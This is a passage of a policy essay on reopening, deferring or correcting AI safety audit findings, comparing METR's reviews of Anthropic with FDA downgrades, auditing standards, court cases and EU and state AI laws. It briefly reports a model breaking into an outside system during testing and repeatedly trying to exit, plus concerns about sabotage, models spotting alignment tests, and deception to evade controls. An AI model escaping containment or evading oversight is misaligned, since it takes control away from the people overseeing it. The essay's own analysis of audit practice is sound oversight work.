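| Graders could read the chain of thought in no more than 0.01% of the model's training samples | The larger leak disclosed in April, if it exposed more than that share of Opus 4.6's training |
| Biological filters block and log requests on every platform open to people outside the company | Contractors' use of models with blocking and logging turned off |
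| No model has gained unauthorised access to an outside system during testing | The January break-in that Anthropic found in August |

These conditions are easy to write with hindsight, but in February an auditor might have overlooked the contractor platforms, just as Anthropic did. A condition covering "every platform" would have caught the problem without anyone thinking of contractors, but broad conditions are breached more often. The auditor would still need the power to reopen a review on its own judgement when a serious fact falls outside every condition.

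Automatic downgrading also has limits. Software can detect that a developer has changed the model version or switched off a filter, if the auditor can monitor the right systems. But in all three cases above, the downgrade would have had to wait until Anthropic noticed the problem and told the auditor. Brundage and colleagues expect certifications to degrade automatically at AAL-3, which is not yet available.

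### How the FDA downgrades generic drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a similar downgrade for years. To sell a generic drug, a manufacturer must show that the body absorbs it about as quickly and as completely as the brand-name original. Contract laboratories run many of these studies. FDA then publishes a rating for the drug in a register called the Orange Book. A rating that starts with A generally means the generic is equivalent to the original, while BX means FDA does not have enough good data to tell.

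In June 2024, FDA rejected study data from Synapse Labs, a contract laboratory in Pune, India, after finding anomalies that indicated falsification. According to FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), the agency changed the rating of every approved, marketed generic that had relied on Synapse's data to BX. Doctors could still prescribe these drugs, but FDA no longer recommended that pharmacists substitute them automatically for the brand-name versions. Manufacturers had 30 days to submit a plan and a year to repeat the study elsewhere or ask FDA to withdraw the approval.

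The FDA had found no sign that the drugs were unsafe or of poor quality. It downgraded them because it no longer had evidence of their equivalence, and it did not wait for new studies. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI findings. Because the FDA notices came out before the repeat studies, they cannot show how many of the original ratings were right.

The downgrade was not entirely automatic, because FDA first had to decide that the data were unreliable. It had sent Synapse a letter about its concerns four months earlier. For Semler Research, another Indian laboratory, about six months passed between the inspection and the downgrade, according to FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2016).

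The case of Raptim Research, a laboratory in Navi Mumbai, took longer still. The FDA inspected work connected to it between 2019 and 2023, sent a letter in August 2024, considered the reply, met the company in February 2025 and announced the downgrade in March (FDA, 2025). The FDA cases therefore support combining judgement with automatic rules. Officials decide whether the evidence is bad, and if it is, every rating that depends on it is downgraded at once.

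FDA can also be selective about which studies it rejects. In the Raptim case, it rejected the in vitro studies (done outside the body) but judged the in vivo studies (done in living subjects) case by case. Manufacturers could justify the existing in vivo data, reanalyse the samples or run a new study. An AI auditor could likewise withdraw a finding that depended on one faulty test and keep another that had independent support.

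European regulators responded more severely to some of the same laboratories. Generics Bulletin's *FDA Deems Synapse’s Clinical Trials ‘Unacceptable’* reported that the European Medicines Agency had recommended suspending 400 medicines tested by Synapse. A suspension resembles a hold on an AI model, while FDA's rating change resembles leaving the model in use with a warning about the evidence. MedShadow, a patient-advocacy group, objected that FDA's approach kept drugs with discredited studies available for another year. The same objection would apply to an AI model if the missing evidence concerned a severe danger, and an auditor's downgrade alone would then be too weak.

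The closest parallel to better elicitation is FDA's downgrade of a generic version of tacrolimus, a transplant drug, which involved no misconduct. FDA tightened its testing recommendations for generic tacrolimus after it had approved several versions. New studies then suggested that Accord Healthcare's version might deliver higher concentrations than the original, and FDA downgraded it. Citeline's *FDA Change In Bioequivalence Requirements Leads To Downgrade Of Accord’s Generic Tacrolimus* reported no problems with five other versions, so the better test cast doubt on one approval without discrediting the others.

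The rating system also lets FDA change a drug's public status without revealing confidential information. FDA cannot legally disclose which manufacturers used a particular laboratory, but anyone can look up whether a generic has a BX rating. Many drugs have that rating for other reasons, so it does not reveal whether a manufacturer used the laboratory. An AI auditor could similarly lower the public status of a finding while keeping the technical details confidential.

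However, a BX rating has practical consequences because pharmacists use it, and FDA can require new studies. AI auditors have no comparable power. A developer could ignore the downgrade unless customers, insurers or regulators attach consequences to an audit's status.

### Whether models change too fast for reopening to matter

A generic drug stays the same while a laboratory repeats the study, but an AI developer may have replaced its model before the auditor finishes retesting it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. On this view, an auditor who retests an old model is using scarce time that should go to the new one.

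This is right for a narrow finding about a model that nobody uses any more. Similarly, under AS 2905, financial auditors generally need to revise only the most recent accounts, even if the error came from an earlier year. An AI auditor could mark an obsolete finding as superseded without reopening the review.

But many findings concern the company more than the model. Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked working biological filters for about eleven months, long enough for several major releases at the usual pace. The error behind the chain-of-thought leak affected the training of at least three models. If METR had reopened its Opus 4.6 review, it could also have learned something about Mythos Preview.

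Developers also use old models as a baseline for assessing new ones. Anthropic, for instance, rated the risk from Mythos Preview relative to that of its previous models. Readers can interpret that comparison only if the earlier assessment was sound, so an error in it can carry over into the new one even after the old model has been retired.

Brundage and colleagues suggest timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings and behaviour that can change daily. Reopening a completed review makes most sense for subjects that change slowly, because a finding from six months ago may still describe the company. For those that change fastest, an auditor would usually do better to test the current system.

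### Whether automatic downgrades would be constant

Developers update AI systems far more often than most regulated companies update their products. If every update or minor discovery triggered a downgrade, most findings would spend most of their time under review, and readers would learn to ignore the warning. One discovery can also affect many findings at once. When FDA rejected the data from two laboratories, Synchron and Panexcell, more than 100 generic drug applications, and possibly as many as 200, lost their equivalence rating, as Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating* reported.

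Narrower conditions would prevent some of this. The auditor could tie each condition to one finding, so that a change to a coding tool would not affect a conclusion about biological filters. It could also flag possible problems and downgrade only for confirmed ones. The auditor should have the final say on the conditions, because a developer would have an incentive to prefer conditions that never fail.

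There also needs to be a limit on when a finding in one review reopens others. In September 2026, the PCAOB narrowed the duty of audit firms to look for similar deficiencies in their other audits (PCAOB, 2026). A firm will have to look only if the original deficiency left, or could leave, a conclusion wrong or without enough evidence. Vien reported in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved the amendments on November 2. The FDA set a similar limit after patients complained about one 300 mg version of the antidepressant bupropion. The agency downgraded that version and told the four other manufacturers to run their own tests, though it expected no problems with their different formulations, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic Bupropion XL Must Be Retested* (2012).

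Frequent downgrades might sometimes be accurate, too. If the conditions behind a finding fail every few weeks, the finding was probably too broad for such an unstable system, and the auditor should replace it with a narrower one. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification, such as how large a capability change must be. They advise auditors not to over-react, which reintroduces some judgement into a process meant to be automatic.

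Someone also has to resolve the flags. Citeline's *Two Concerta Generics Lose Therapeutic Equivalency Rating* reported that FDA gave the makers of two generic versions of Concerta, a drug for attention deficit disorder, six months to prove the generics were equivalent or face their withdrawal from the market. According to Pink Sheet, FDA's formal notice came almost two years after it downgraded the drugs' ratings. An AI developer could release several new models in that time, so a flag on an audit finding would need a deadline, after which the finding would be withdrawn automatically unless the auditor had confirmed it.

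## The case for letting findings stand until the next review

An audit report describes a developer on a stated date, using the evidence the auditor had by then. METR's Frontier Risk Report, for example, gives an assessment window of February 16 to March 16, 2026, so readers can tell how old its findings are. If someone discovers a new fact in June, the auditor can examine it in the next report, which will have its own date and evidence. Nobody seems to have defended this approach at length for AI, but most of the argument for it can be drawn from auditing rules, METR's practice and two legal precedents.

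The main argument is that a review that restarts with every new fact may never finish. METR spent 52 days on one 2026 review of Anthropic, from receiving the first documents to handing over its completed drafts. Suppose that relevant facts turn up at random, once a month on average, and each one sends the reviewer back to the beginning. The review would then take about 140 days on average. With two such facts a month, it would take about 15 months, and the model would probably be obsolete before anyone read the finding. (If a review needs T uninterrupted days and a new fact arrives every m days on average, the expected length is m(e^(T/m) − 1) days.)

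This exaggerates the problem, since a sensible auditor would retest only the claims the new fact affects. But even a partial retest takes time, and frontier developers change their models and find their own mistakes often enough that an auditor has to leave some new facts for the next review.

A fixed cut-off also lets readers compare developers over the same period, which they could not do if the auditor updated its finding on one company in June and left the others as they stood in March. It also stops a developer from delaying a bad finding by sending the auditor new material just before each deadline.

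### Before and after publication

AS 2905 applies only after a company has issued its accounts. Before then, the PCAOB directs auditors to AS 2801. AI auditors need the same distinction, because postponing a finding affects readers differently from leaving a published one in place.

When a new fact emerges after the evidence cut-off but before publication, nobody is relying on the finding yet. The auditor can delay publication to examine the fact, at the risk that the developer releases the model first and people have to decide without an audit. Or it can publish on time and tell readers which fact it did not examine. The cut-off date justifies leaving the fact unexamined, but not hiding it. An auditor who knows about a serious problem on the day of publication and says nothing misleads its readers, even if the problem came to light after the cut-off.

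METR stated in a footnote to a review it completed on April 27, 2026, that its conclusions covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had published its risk assessment of the more capable Mythos Preview almost three weeks earlier. METR's conclusions could therefore remain accurate after Mythos Preview appeared, though they were less useful to anyone worried about Anthropic's newest model.

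Regulators, customers and others may already be using a published finding. They will probably keep using it if the auditor leaves it in place, so the auditor needs a better reason to wait than it did before publication.

### Correcting through the next report

AS 2905 allows a narrow form of deferral. When the accounts for the next period are imminent, a company may disclose a correction in those accounts instead of reissuing the old ones, "so that disclosure is not delayed". If the next report is due in a week, a reissued version of the old one would hardly reach readers any sooner.

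The allowance changes only where the correction appears. The auditor must still confirm the fact first, and the new report must disclose the revision.

The allowance is harder to justify the further away the next report is. If it is five months away, readers rely for five months on a finding the auditor knows needs correcting, and they gain nothing from the delay. The PCAOB doesn't define "imminent" as a number of days, but when a correction needs a long investigation, a non-reliance notice can warn readers in the meantime.

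Under AS 2905, auditors should also consider how long ago the accounts were published when they judge whether anyone still relies on them. A late-discovered fact is therefore easiest to defer near the end of a reporting cycle, when fewer people rely on the old report and the new one is nearly ready. Deferral is hardest to justify in the weeks after publication, when the finding has the most influence.

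Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). On the longer schedule, a fact discovered in the first week could go unreported for almost half a year, longer than the usual interval between major model releases. Anthropic's correction about its contractor platforms resembles the PCAOB allowance in form, because its August report openly revised February's rating. But the August report may have been about four months away when Anthropic discovered the problem. AS 2905 does not bind Anthropic, but an auditor following it would struggle to call a report that far off imminent.

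### METR's paired reviews

In its 2026 reviews of Anthropic, METR tied each finding to a particular version of a document. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published two reviews together, one of the version Anthropic shared on February 11 and one of a March 3 revision that Anthropic wrote in response to METR's comments.

The revision led METR to drop two objections it had graded as significant and six as minor. One significant objection concerned Anthropic's claim that its training was relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own. Anthropic had argued mainly from the incentives in reinforcement learning, and METR replied that such goals could plausibly arise in other stages of training, such as the initial training on large amounts of text. The other was that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage,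 ideally as claims a test could disprove.

After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim about training. It still concluded overall that the risk was very low but not negligible, and it still had doubts about Anthropic's alignment tests, which a model might recognise as tests.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, again contains an original and an updated review. The original review assesses the report as it stood on April 27. This time, the updated review came out before Anthropic had revised the report, and assumes that Anthropic will make two corrections.

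The more important correction concerned the staff survey. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, but it told METR in correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR called the published result inaccurate. The other correction added the word "modest". The survey had asked what the model could do with modest improvements to the software around it, and Anthropic had slightly overstated the result by leaving the word out.

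Both times, METR recommends that readers use the original review, because it covers the report as METR received it. The original review also preserves a record of what the developer claimed before an outsider objected. If METR had published only the updated reviews, a developer could have submitted a careless report, fixed whatever METR noticed and appeared careful all along.

METR also promised a further review if Anthropic's updated public report contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions. The promise covers changes to that report, not new facts about the model. Anthropic disclosed its larger chain-of-thought leak in a report on Mythos Preview, so the leak alone would not have triggered the review promised for Opus 4.6.

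METR has not adopted a general policy of leaving facts that emerge late for the next review. It assessed a fixed version of Anthropic's sabotage report, and when Anthropic revised the report, METR had an updated review ready the next day.

The survey provides a small example of a correction that waited for a later review, though apparently not by plan. METR's March review counted the participant who never directly answered among the five who changed their answers. The correction appeared about eight weeks later, in a review of a different report. The delay did little harm because METR had already called the survey weak evidence in March.

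The automated-research review also supports deferral. METR found Anthropic's original evidence inadequate and agreed with the company's conclusion only because of later evidence, including the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating research in any dangerous field. Without this later evidence, METR would probably have requested much more information from Anthropic, and the question might have needed a longer investigation.

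However, the later evidence could just as easily have gone against Anthropic. And a lack of bad news is reassuring only if someone would have noticed a problem. In its March review, METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Nobody yet knew about the January break-in, which Anthropic discovered only in August.

### The Elk Creek Dam

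American environmental law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Before a federal agency takes a major action that could significantly affect the environment, it must publish a study of the effects. Building a dam can take many years, and new information will almost certainly emerge during that time.

In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when such information requires a new study. The Army Corps of Engineers had studied the effects of a dam on Oregon's Elk Creek in 1971 and published a supplement in 1980. Four local organisations wanted the courts to stop construction until the Corps had written a second supplement. The dam was about one-third complete when the Court ruled.

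The organisations relied mainly on a 1985 memorandum by two state biologists, who warned that 60 to 80% fewer young spring chinook salmon would survive if the river were one degree Celsius warmer in January. The biologists also suspected that an existing dam nearby had contributed to a disease outbreak among adult salmon. The organisations also pointed to soil maps from 1982, which might have implied that the new dam would make the river muddier than the Corps had predicted.

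The Corps examined the claims and published a shorter report on them instead of writing a second supplement. By then, state scientists had reduced their estimate of the salmon losses to between 30 and 40%. The Corps calculated that the dam would noticeably warm the river only in July, August and December, and by at most 0.6 degrees. It also hired two outside experts, who found faults in the study behind the memorandum.

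The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the Corps. The Court reasoned that if agencies had to write a new study whenever new information arrived, they would always be waiting for updates, and each update would be out of date by the time they made a decision. This is close to the argument for leaving new facts until the next review in AI audits.

But the Court also rejected the idea that an agency could ignore new information once it had approved a project. Whether an agency needs a new study depends on "the value of the new information to the still pending decisionmaking process". The agency must write a supplement if major federal action remains and the new information shows that this action would have significant effects the agency has not already considered. The Court had little doubt that the Corps would have needed a supplement if the information in the memorandum and the maps had all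 been new and accurate. The Corps had a duty to look carefully at the evidence whatever it eventually decided, and courts should not automatically accept an agency's argument that its decision is final.

Applied to AI, the test would let an auditor leave a finding alone if it concerned a retired model and no longer influenced any decision. It would give a finding much less protection if customers still used the model or the developer was using it as a baseline for its next release. The auditor would also have to examine a plausible new fact before deciding that it could wait. The auditor could then publish a short explanation, as the Corps did, of why the fact did not justify reopening the review.

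The comparison has an important weakness. The Corps was building the dam and also deciding whether its own study needed more work, so it was more like a developer than an independent auditor. The Court deferred to the Corps's technical judgement, but only after checking that the Corps had reasoned about the evidence. If an AI developer alone decided that a new fact could wait, there might be nobody to check its reasoning. The auditor should therefore make that decision and give its reasons.

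The Court also took the biologists' failure to alert the Corps promptly as a sign that their concerns were less serious. AI auditors should be slower to draw that conclusion. An employee may keep quiet about a serious problem because of a confidentiality agreement or fear of losing their job.

### Facebook's acquisition of WhatsApp

In a clearer case of a late-discovered fact, the European Commission punished Facebook without withdrawing its original finding. When Facebook asked for approval to buy the messaging company WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. The ability to match accounts mattered because combined data might have strengthened Facebook's position in online advertising. The Commission approved the deal that October. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with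 their Facebook identities.

In 2017, the European Commission concluded that automatically matching Facebook and WhatsApp accounts had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this (*Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*). It fined the company for giving incorrect or misleading information twice, once in its application and once in reply to a question. Companies owe the Commission accurate information whether or not it affects the outcome.

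The Commission could have withdrawn its approval, as Mondaq noted, but its finding did not depend on Facebook's false denial that it could match accounts automatically. In 2014, in what it called an "even if" assessment, the Commission had asked whether the merger would harm competition if Facebook could match the accounts, and had concluded that it would not. In advertising, for example, other companies would still offer targeted ads, and a great deal of user data would remain outside Facebook's exclusive control.

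AI auditors could make their findings more durable in the same way. An auditor might conclude that a model's safeguards are adequate even if the model is much better at hacking than the developer's tests suggest. If someone later elicits stronger hacking from the model, the auditor can compare the new result with the ability it had assumed. The finding may stand without a new review, as long as the model's real ability is no greater than the assumed one and the safeguards have not changed.

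The auditor has to write its "even if" analysis before the new fact emerges, or at least be more suspicious of one it writes afterwards. An auditor that has already published a favourable finding has a motive to decide that the new fact would have made no difference. The Commission's reasoning is more credible because it tested the assumption in 2014, before it had to justify a fine or defend its approval.

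Agence Europe's *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp* reported that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, welcomed the fine but regretted that the Commission had not reconsidered its approval of the merger. The Commission had said in December 2016, when it sent Facebook its formal objections, that the merger was not in question. It announced the fine five months later.

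Both legal cases support deferral only up to a point. The Corps and the Commission each considered whether the new information undermined their decision before leaving it in place, rather than postponing that question until the next scheduled study. The cases best support deferral that begins with a quick check now and leaves the full examination to the next review if the check finds nothing urgent.

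### When waiting fails

Deferring a new fact works only if another review will cover it reasonably soon. Many reviews of frontier developers have no set date, and the next one may be too narrow to include the fact. METR's October review, for instance, covered only one version of Anthropic's August report. An auditor that defers a fact should therefore say when it will examine it, and reopen the earlier review if it misses that date.

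Waiting is also hard to justify when people are still using the finding to make decisions, such as an insurer setting a price or a regulator deciding whether to let a model into a sensitive market. A quick check may not show whether the finding is wrong, but the auditor can tell these people that it is in question. Anthropic's late correction about the contractor platforms left readers relying on the old rating, though it did not prolong the models' exposure because the gap in the filters had already closed.

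Auditors cannot always wait for the next report, because some decisions cannot be reversed. The Supreme Court has said that environmental studies are meant to keep agencies from acting on incomplete information and regretting it when it is too late. Publishing a model's weights carries a similar risk, because anyone can copy them and no later audit can get them back. If a fact discovered after an audit suggests that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor needs to examine that fact before the release, even if the next scheduled review is only a week away.

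## The case for requiring corrected disclosures from the developer

An auditor can act on a new fact only after hearing about it, and the developer usually knows first. Anthropic itself found the chain-of-thought leak, the missing filters on its contractor platforms and the fourth break-in during testing. If a developer has to correct its own disclosures, the duty begins when its staff find the mistake, even if the auditor hasn't heard about it yet.

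The developer can also correct the record faster than an outside auditor can. An auditor has to ask for evidence and wait for answers, and one of METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic took 52 days. A developer may need weeks to work out what a new fact means, but it can tell the public within days that an earlier claim was wrong, without waiting for a new audit.

It also seems fair to make the developer responsible for the correction, because it made the claim, sells the model, and holds nearly all the evidence. An auditor with a small staff and temporary access is badly placed to keep the developer's claims accurate.

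The case for requiring developers to correct their disclosures is strongest where there is no audit to reopen. Of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois's requires developers to hire an independent auditor, and that requirement starts in 2028. Many published claims about AI models will not have been covered by a completed audit, so only the developer will be able to correct them.

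Nobody seems to have made this full case for AI audits, but legislators have made parts of it. According to the findings in the New York State Senate's text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, timely incident reports let the government monitor threats if advanced capabilities emerge. The European Commission fined Facebook on the related principle that a company must give a regulator accurate answers, even when a false answer would not have changed the regulator's decision.

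### The European Union

The EU comes closest to imposing a general duty to correct disclosures. Under its AI Act (2024), a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model this large could pose risks across the EU market. If the Commission discovers an unreported model above the threshold, it can designate the model as posing such risks. An undeclared training run of this size can therefore be a breach regardless of the model's capabilities, at least if the developer intends to offer the model in the EU.

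The duty to update comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe this justification has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include serious incidents involving a similar model and advances in testing methods that cast doubt on the original assessment.

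Those examples cover facts discovered late. If a tester with a better prompting method gets dangerous results from an unchanged model, the signatory has to revisit its report. The Code gives the signatory a "reasonable" time to complete the update, then five business days to send it to the AI Office. Signatories generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months anyway.

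The threshold still leaves room for argument. Anthropic did not rely much on readable chains of thought in its case for Opus 4.6, so it could have argued that its justification largely held despite the leak. The AI Office would also see the update before the public did. Signatories publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the EU rules provide less of the public correction used to justify requiring corrected disclosures.

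The European Commission can check what a developer tells it. It can demand documents and information, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either through an ordinary software interface or with deeper access that can include source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Refusing access for an evaluation carries the same maximum fine. The Commission does not have to prove that the developer lied, because negligence is enough.

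Neither the Act nor the Code has a rule for withdrawing an outside evaluator's report that proves wrong. The developer updates its own Model Report, but the evaluator's conclusion can stay unchanged.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and put their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027.

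California also passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 makes auditors register with the state, and SB 813 lets some of them seek an official credential, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. Neither law makes a developer commission an audit, so CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, could mislead readers.

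| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
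| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Material change to an auditor's published registration details | 90 days | Government Operations Agency | Unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct covered audits from 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | AI office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
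| New York RAISE Act | Material change to the developer's registration statement | Renewal when the change occurs, or every two years | The same AI office | $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
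| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit report | 30 days after the developer receives it | The public, the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Material change to the developer's registration statement | Renewal when the change occurs, or every year | Emergency Management Agency | $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information |

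New York and Illinois, like California, collect summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months. The California deadlines come from the comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

The short deadlines apply to a narrow set of events. In New York and Illinois, an incident is critical if it causes catastrophic harm, or if someone is hurt after a developer loses control of a model or an outsider gains access to its weights. An incident is also critical if, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's definition is similar. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, amendments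 narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm.

Discovering a new capability or an undeclared training run is not an incident under these definitions. Anthropic's three late-discovered facts from 2026 probably would not have qualified either. The chain-of-thought leak and the missing filters were company errors with no known injuries. The January break-in came closer, but it hurt nobody, and Anthropic's account describes a model that kept trying to exit, not one that deceived its developer.

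When an incident does qualify, a New York or Illinois developer that learns more after filing its first report "may file an amended report". A report written within 72 hours will often contain mistakes, which the developer can leave uncorrected unless another rule applies.

### False statements and honest mistakes

The most promising of those other rules is a ban on false statements. All three states forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. They exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

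Suppose a developer announces in March, after careful testing, that its model cannot write working attack code. In June its staff discover that it can. The March announcement is exempt because the developer honestly and reasonably believed it. Nothing in the New York or Illinois text expressly requires a correction in June. An attorney general could argue that leaving the claim on the developer's website after June amounts to making it again, this time without good faith. That reading seems sensible, but the developer could reply that the law punishes developers for making false statements, but not for failing to withdraw them. Neither law has taken effect yet, so no court has ruled on the question.

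Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. These duties work much better for changes made after a report is published than for facts that were already true but discovered later. If the developer waits until its next release to publish the June discovery, the state laws will in practice have led to deferral.

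The developer could correct an earlier claim in its internal-use summaries within about three months. But these summaries cover only risks from the developer's own use of its models, and New York and Illinois exempt them from public-records requests. So a regulator might learn that the claim was wrong while customers kept relying on it.

The only explicit penalty for failing to correct false information applies to registration statements. New York and Illinois can charge a developer $1,000 for each day that an error in its statement remains, but the contents listed in the laws are only items such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. Regulators may ask for more, and either state could use this power to require safety information. Without that requirement, a developer would face no equivalent daily penalty for leaving a false capability claim uncorrected.

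The larger penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.006% for one with $50 billion in revenue. The EU maximum for the larger company would be $1.5 billion. State legislators had considered higher penalties. California's bill once set a maximum of $10 million, and New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. Under the Illinois act only the Attorney General can sue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), so a customer who relied on a false claim would have to sue under another law.

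### New York's preparations since October 2026

New York has the clearest route to a stronger rule because its AI office may add reporting and publication requirements, including ones for information that emerges after a critical incident. The office could require developers to file amended reports, or to issue a public notice when they find that a published risk summary was wrong.

The office has started with more basic work. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened its filing portal and set quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the state's Attorney General announced a unit on November 17 to lead enforcement of the Act, and that her office has encouraged employees in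 the AI industry to come forward as whistleblowers. None of these steps creates a general duty to correct a safety claim.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help New York's AI office review developers' safety frameworks. This could give the office some technical means of questioning a developer's correction. But a framework describes what a company intends to do, so an evaluator would need other evidence to establish what it did.

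### What the state laws do about a completed audit

SB 53 does not require audits and has no rule for an audit that turns out to be wrong. A large developer has to describe how much outside evaluators were involved in its assessments, but it has no separate duty to tell readers if an evaluator's conclusion later proves wrong.

New York is in the same position. The final RAISE Act dropped the third-party audit that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In May 2026, Senator Gounardes introduced a bill to add independent verification of compliance (New York State Senate, 2026). Until New York adopts such a requirement, there will be no completed audit under the law to correct.

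California's auditor laws will require registered auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could see what an auditor knew. Auditors will also have to correct their registration details within 90 days of a material change, but the registration duties that Mondaq describes do not include withdrawing or correcting an audit report.

This matters more because an audit can help a company limit its legal liability for harm caused by AI, according to Mondaq, which gives the developer a reason to leave a favourable report uncorrected. Regulators could remove that incentive by making any legal benefit depend on prompt correction. They may also act sooner than planned, since an executive order of September 18 brought some deadlines under the two laws forward by about a year.

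Illinois is the only one of the three that requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The law also requires developers to keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

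Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. The statutory wording is a little narrower, since the auditor checks compliance with only one section, which covers the developer's safety framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and public statements. The 72-hour incident deadline is in a different section, although the framework must still describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical incidents.

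The Illinois audit tests whether a developer complied with its framework, so the auditor's finding may remain true after a new capability is discovered. A developer can run every test the framework calls for, pass the audit honestly, and still miss an ability that a better tester later finds and that makes the model more dangerous than anyone had thought.

An undeclared training run would do more damage to the audit. The framework must cover the developer's frontier models and address catastrophic risk from using them internally. If the run produced a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and the developer kept that model outside its framework, an auditor who had reported full compliance was probably wrong.

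The Act requires the developer to publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and requires another audit the following year. It has no express procedure for reopening, correcting or withdrawing a report in between.

### Could accepted auditing standards fill the gap in Illinois?

Illinois's requirement that the auditor conduct the audit "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" might supply the missing procedure. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the American Institute of CPAs' standards for financial audits. These include a counterpart to the PCAOB's AS 2905, with its duty to investigate and warn. If the Illinois legislature meant to adopt the whole body of standards, it may have adopted that duty too.

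The access rules somewhat support this reading. Developers must give the auditor whatever is reasonably necessary for the auditor's "obligations" under the audit subsection. If those obligations include revisiting a faulty report, the auditor could claim access to the evidence again after publication.

A developer could reply that the standards apply to how the auditor conducts the audit, which arguably ends with the report. It could add that the Institute's rules were written for company accounts, and that many of them make little sense for an AI safety framework. It could also point out that the legislature added "best practices", which suggests that lawmakers may have wanted generally competent work more than adherence to one profession's rules.

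Other parts of the Act fit poorly with a continuing duty. Its civil penalties fall on developers, including any that fail to commission an audit, and it names no penalty for an auditor who ignores new evidence. Developers may also restrict auditors' note-taking and stop them from keeping copies. An auditor without working papers would struggle to judge months later whether a new fact undermined the finding.

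The US Government Accountability Office's *Government Auditing Standards* (the Yellow Book) would be an easier fit, because they cover audits of programmes and compliance as well as accounts. Under the Yellow Book, auditors who discover after publication that they lacked enough evidence for a finding should notify known users, take the report off their website and post a notice of its removal. They then decide whether further work would let them reissue it. An Illinois court could treat this as a best practice, but the Act does not mention the Yellow Book, and the rule concerns inadequate evidence, which is not quite the same as a fact that a careful auditor could not have found.

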